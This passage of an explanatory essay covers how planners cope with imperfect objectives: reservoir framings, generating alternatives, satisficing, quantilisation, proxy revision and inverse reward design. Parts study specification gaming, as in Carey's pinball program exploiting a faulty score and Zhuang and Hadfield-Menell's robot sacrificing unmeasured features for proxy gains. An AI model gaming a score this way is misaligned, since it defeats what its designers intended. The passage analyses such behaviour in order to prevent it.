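The planner also has to decide how to measure each objective. In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) studied this choice on Vietnam's Red River, where four large reservoirs provide hydropower, supply irrigation water and protect Hanoi from floods. Keeping the reservoirs full generates more power but leaves less room to catch a flood. The researchers kept the three objectives separate, partly because one can unexpectedly dominate a combined score. They stated the objectives in four ways, the "rival framings", and had a computer search for the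 Pareto set of operating rules under each.

Two of the framings were designed to be cautious. The first used 50 simulated 20-year periods. It penalised water levels at Hanoi very steeply above 11.25 metres, to keep the river below the 13.4-metre dikes. It then averaged the penalty over each period and minimised the worst of the 50 averages. The second used 1,000 separate years and minimised the flood peak that only 1 per cent of years exceed. It treated the time the river spent above six metres as a separate objective.

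Several of the rules from the first framing failed to protect Hanoi against a 100-year flood (one with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year), though they did well on every measure of hydropower the researchers used. They failed because damage was averaged over the years, so dry years could hide a disaster. A flood that does 100 points of damage once in 20 years averages 5 points a year, the same as a small flood that does 5 points every year.

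The second framing led to rules that protected the city against the 100-year flood, even in a new simulation with 100 times as many years. These rules also kept flood damage low on the first framing's measure, so their advantage did not depend on which measure the researchers used. However, they yielded less hydropower.

Asking officials what they wanted would not have exposed the problem, because a government committee had suggested the steep penalty and the first framing looked like the caution the ministry had asked for. Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Implications of Preference and Problem Formulation on the Operating Policies*, found that whether reservoir rules hold up on new data depends at least as much on how analysts state the objectives as on how well they optimise.

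Comparing framings takes a lot of computation. The Red River searches used about 2.1 million hours of processor time. The comparison also tests only the objectives that somebody has listed. All four framings covered power, irrigation and floods, so comparing them would not show whether the reservoirs also held back silt that the delta needs.

### Very different plans that score nearly as well

The Pareto set can leave out the best plan. Suppose D is the only one of the authority's four plans that doesn't require demolishing a neighbourhood. D might be the best plan on full reflection, but the authority dropped it because neither of the two objectives was about housing.

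The engineer E. Downey Brill argued in 1979 that if a public planning model lacks important objectives, the best plan may well be one that the model rates as inferior. He therefore wanted planners to use optimisation to produce good but very different plans for people to examine, and he and his colleagues developed a method for this called modelling to generate alternatives. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* also recommends using optimisation to find options worth a closer look when people disagree about what the problem is.

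The method works like this:

1. Find the plan with the best score.
2. Decide how much worse a score would be acceptable, for example 5 per cent.
3. Among the plans within that margin, find the one that makes the least use of whatever the earlier plans relied on.
4. Repeat, steering away from all the plans found so far, until nothing new turns up.
5. Ask people to compare the plans, including on things the score omits.

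Suppose a region needs 100 units of power. A unit costs $40 from onshore wind, $42 from offshore wind and $43 from solar, and any source can replace any other. The cheapest plan is all onshore wind, at $4,000. With a 5 per cent margin, the region can spend $4,200, which is enough to get all its power from offshore wind and build nothing on land. A third plan uses as little wind of either kind as that budget allows, with about 67 units from solar and 33 from onshore wind. Residents who dislike turbines can then choose among these plans.

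Energy planners have found similar freedom in real systems. In 2021 Fabian Neumann and Tom Brown applied the method to a model of a fully renewable European power system. Spending 0.5 per cent more than the minimum cost allowed a wide range of designs. But staying within 10 per cent of the minimum still required either onshore or offshore wind, along with some hydrogen storage and a stronger transmission network.

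In 2016 Evelina Trutnevyte compared the British power system's actual development from 1990 to 2014 with the cheapest path in a model. The actual path cost 9 to 23 per cent more, depending on the assumptions. A planner who looks only at plans within 5 per cent of the minimum cost might therefore miss the kind of system that a country builds. Some of the extra cost probably came from mistakes and bad forecasts, so it doesn't measure how much people valued things other than cost.

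The right margin is hard to set because it depends on how wrong the score is. In the delivery example, the monthly bulk shipment scored 95 and the best plan, using the firm's own trucks, scored 70. The trucks would make the list only if the firm accepted scores more than 26 per cent below the top. With a smaller margin, every plan on the list might make customers wait.

### Searching less hard

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gives the example of an executive who asks her assistant to get her to a meeting in a nearby city as fast as possible. A taxi would take 90 minutes and the train 100, including the wait. A helicopter would take 65 minutes, and a driver willing to break the speed limit would take 60. The assistant keeps looking for something faster, and eventually considers clearing a street for a private jet to take off and having a skydiving instructor jump with her onto the hotel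 roof.

The assistant thought of taxis and trains first because people often use them, and people often use them because they usually work well. He lost the benefit of that knowledge when he searched further. He could have stopped sooner or asked what else mattered to her.

Cotton-Barratt suggests that it is often worth spending 3 to 30 per cent of an activity's time on thinking about its purpose. He supports this with a rough calculation, in which each doubling of that time makes the work 10 per cent better. If t is the share of time spent on the purpose, and output is proportional to the time left for the work, the total value is proportional to

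t^0.14 × (1 − t)

which is highest when t is about 12 per cent. The ends of his range correspond to improvements of about 2 and 35 per cent per doubling, so 30 per cent makes sense only when the purpose is quite unclear.

The social scientist Herbert Simon called stopping sooner "satisficing", which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The executive might accept any journey under two hours. But this doesn't determine which acceptable plan to choose, and the skydiving plan also takes under two hours.

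In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more precise rule called quantilisation. The planner ranks the plans that people would ordinarily make, then picks one at random from the top fraction, q. For example, with 100 proposals from engineers and a q of 0.1, the planner would pick at random from the ten that score best.

This limits the expected harm from anything the score omits. Let D(a) be the chance that ordinary planning produces plan a, and Q(a) the chance that quantilisation selects it. Plans outside the top share have no chance of selection. Plans inside it keep their usual proportions, but the planner must scale their chances up by 1/q so that they add up to 1. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If h(a) is the hidden harm from plan a, and it is never negative, then adding up over all plans gives

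Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) points out that with q = 0.1, it is at most ten times as high.

Suppose one ordinary plan in 1,000 hides a disaster costing $10 million, so picking an ordinary plan at random has an expected cost of $10,000. A quantilising planner picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of these plans. At worst, all the disastrous plans are in that tenth, so one in 100 of its plans is disastrous and the expected cost is $100,000. This limit holds even if the planner doesn't know what the disaster would be. A planner who always takes the top-scoring plan could be certain to lose $10 million if the feature that causes the disaster also raises the score.

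A smaller q gives a better score and a weaker guarantee. Suppose that ordinary plans have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and cause one point of hidden harm on average:

| Top share, q | Average score | Most harm to expect | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy ordinary plans) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 50 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |

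A q of about 0.14 gives the best guarantee. If ordinary plans caused 50 points of hidden harm on average, the planner would get the best guarantee by copying them without selecting among them.

The guarantee is useful only if ordinary plans seldom cause disasters. If a tenth of ordinary plans cause disasters, every plan in the top tenth may be one of them. Plans a computer generates at random do not count as ordinary, because nobody has learned from experience which of them to avoid.

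Repeated choices can also weaken the guarantee. If harm comes only from a particular combination of two plans, choosing each plan from the top tenth can make that combination 100 times as likely. A harmful combination of ten plans can become ten billion times as likely. If each plan causes harm separately and the harms add up, the total expected harm can increase only tenfold.

A planner could instead subtract a penalty for unusual plans and choose the plan with the highest remaining score. *when to use quantilization* explains that this does not give the same protection, because one plan is still certain to be chosen and all the hidden harm could be in that plan. With a lottery, no single plan is certain to be chosen, but an official who chose a bridge by lot would have trouble defending the decision.

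*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisation on three simple games, using programs that learned from records of people playing and from a faulty score. In a pinball game, for example, the score rewarded trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the paper assumed the designer did not want. In all three games, programs that copied the top-scoring human play did better on the true goal than programs that maximised the faulty score. But they beat a program that copied all the human play in only one game, and did somewhat worse in the other two. Quantilisation was therefore safer than maximising the faulty score, but the results are weak evidence that it improves on ordinary behaviour.

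### Revising the figure along the way

Quantilisation uses one figure throughout, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a planner who checks the results at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or stops. In their model, a robot optimises the proxy. They prove that, without further assumptions, the planner can guarantee against a loss only by switching the robot off at once, because the robot might destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the score.

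Their result about small steps offers a way round this if the robot wastes nothing. At each check, the planner updates the proxy to cover the most sensitive features, those that add the most true utility per unit of budget. If the robot works slowly enough between checks, every round brings a gain. But the gains can stop before the best state. To reach it, the planner must trade only the most sensitive feature against the least sensitive one and hold everything else constant.

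Suppose a delivery service has three features, its true utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 264. Raising the lowest feature then adds the most utility for a given increase in the sum of squares.

| Stage | Speed | Condition of goods | Courtesy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Trade speed for condition | 11.4 | 11.4 | 2 | 24.8 |
| Trade speed for courtesy | 8.2 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 27.8 |
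| Trade condition for courtesy | 8.2 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 28.0 |

Optimising three simple proxies in turn achieved nearly all of the highest possible true utility of 28.1. Maximising speed permanently would have reduced the other two features to their lowest levels.

Neth objects that the planner used a proxy because it lacked certain abilities, and that this scheme requires almost all of them. The firm must be able to measure each feature when its turn comes, know how much each one adds to true utility, and hold constant the features it isn't measuring.

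Neth's own suggestion requires less, because the planner needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. The planner optimises the best available proxy for as long as things seem to be getting better overall. If they start to get worse, the planner stops and tries to build a better proxy. This may not lead to the best plan, and it may bring no improvement at all if the decline begins immediately.

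Even that is hard to know, as Neth acknowledges. When the goal depends on things nobody can measure, people may disagree about whether life is getting better. The effects may also take time to appear. In the happiness and beauty example, true utility rose from 6.00 to 6.58, then fell to 6.00, 5.17 and 4.25. If each step takes a year, a planner who sees the results at once will notice the fall at the end of the second year and stop at 6.00, the starting value. If the results arrive a year late, the planner will stop at 5.17. Reversible steps would let the planner return to 6.58 in either case.

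The planner also has to work out why results got worse. If customers leave in the year that a firm adopts a new delivery plan, the plan may be at fault, or a competitor may have cut its prices. A firm that drops its plan whenever results get worse will abandon some good plans in bad years. Adopting the new plan at only some depots would help the firm tell the two causes apart, since a competitor's price cut should affect all of them.

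People may see revising a measure as moving the goalposts. Neth defends the practice in arguments about AI, where sceptics often propose a new test of intelligence after a program passes the old one. If the old test was an imperfect proxy, the program's success may have exposed the flaw. But a manager who raises a target just before bonuses are due could offer the same defence, so organisations should say in advance what would lead them to change a measure.

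### Treating the figure as evidence

A planner who receives a figure from somebody else can ask why that person chose it. *Inverse Reward Design*, the source of the example about the robot and the lava, has the robot treat its stated objective as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer presumably chose an objective that would produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. The robot therefore considers which true goals would have made that choice sensible:

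P(true goal | stated objective) ∝ P(stated objective | true goal) × P(true goal)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term depends on the situations the designer was thinking of. If none of them contained lava, the designer would have chosen the same objective whether they thought lava was harmless or terrible. The objective is therefore no evidence that lava is safe, so a cautious robot drives around it.

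The same reasoning applies if the delivery firm's director asks for the most parts per thousand dollars while thinking only of plans that ship at least weekly. She would have asked for this whether or not she minded longer waits, so her request is not evidence either way. Suppose the planner thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. The monthly bulk shipment is worth 95 if she doesn't mind the waits and 40 if she does, an average of 67.5. If the firm's own trucks are worth 70 either way, they are the better choice, even though the bulk shipment delivers more parts per thousand dollars.

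The planner could also ask her. Half the time, she would say that waits don't matter and the firm would gain 95. Otherwise it would use its trucks and gain 70. The average is 82.5, so asking is worth up to 12.5 points. If she had already considered monthly shipments when she chose the figure, her choice would be good evidence that she didn't mind the waits.

This approach is more cautious about new situations than taking the figure literally, so it can reject new plans that would have turned out well. It also works only if the planner realises that waiting times might matter.

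### The case for optimising fully

Each of these safeguards can lower the value a planner expects to get, and sometimes there is no reason to accept that loss. When the city was choosing among 100 clinic sites, its errors were random, equally large for every site and independent of true value. The top-scoring site was worth 1.77 on average. Drawing lots among the ten top-scoring sites would have reduced the expected value to about 1.2, a loss of nearly a third, and there was no hidden disaster for the lottery to help avoid.

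The choice also depends on how bad the hidden effects could be. Carey shows that if a plan can be only so much worse than its score but any amount better, the best guarantee comes either from full optimisation or from copying ordinary plans. For example, if the top plan scores 100 and no plan can be more than 20 points worse than its score, the top plan is worth at least 80, which is more than copying ordinary plans with an average score of 50 can guarantee. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only copying ordinary plans gives any guarantee, because the large benefits that offset the harms among ordinary plans may be missing from the top-scoring share.

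Ordinary plans can also be bad. If nobody has treated a disease successfully, staying close to past treatments means accepting their failures, so it is reasonable to search hard for a better drug, especially if the final trials measure survival.

### Which response suits which doubt

The best response depends on what the planner is unsure of:

| Source of doubt | Suitable response | What it needs |
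|---|---|---|
| How much weight each listed objective deserves | Keep the objectives apart | Someone entitled to choose among the survivors |
| How to measure a listed objective | Compare rival framings | A model that can score every plan on every measure |
| Whether the list of objectives is complete | Generate very different plans | People who can recognise a better plan |
| Whether high-scoring plans hide a disaster | Quantilise | Ordinary plans that rarely end badly |
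| Whether the figure will keep working | Revise it or stop | Prompt results and reversible steps |
| What the person who set the figure meant | Treat it as evidence, and ask | Some idea of which plans they had in mind |
| Random error only, equally large for every plan | Optimise fully | Good reason to rule out the other doubts |

A planner can often combine these responses. The river authority could score floods and fisheries separately, generate several different plans, and begin with works it can undo. But generating alternatives conflicts with quantilising, because it deliberately looks for the unusual plans that quantilising avoids.

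The choice between those two depends on whether people can recognise a bad plan from its description. Residents can see that a flood wall would run through their neighbourhood, so showing them unusual plans is fairly safe. Nobody could have told from a description of encainide that it would kill heart patients. When harm is that hard to foresee, the planner has more reason to stay close to what people have already tried, or to test anything new on a small scale first.
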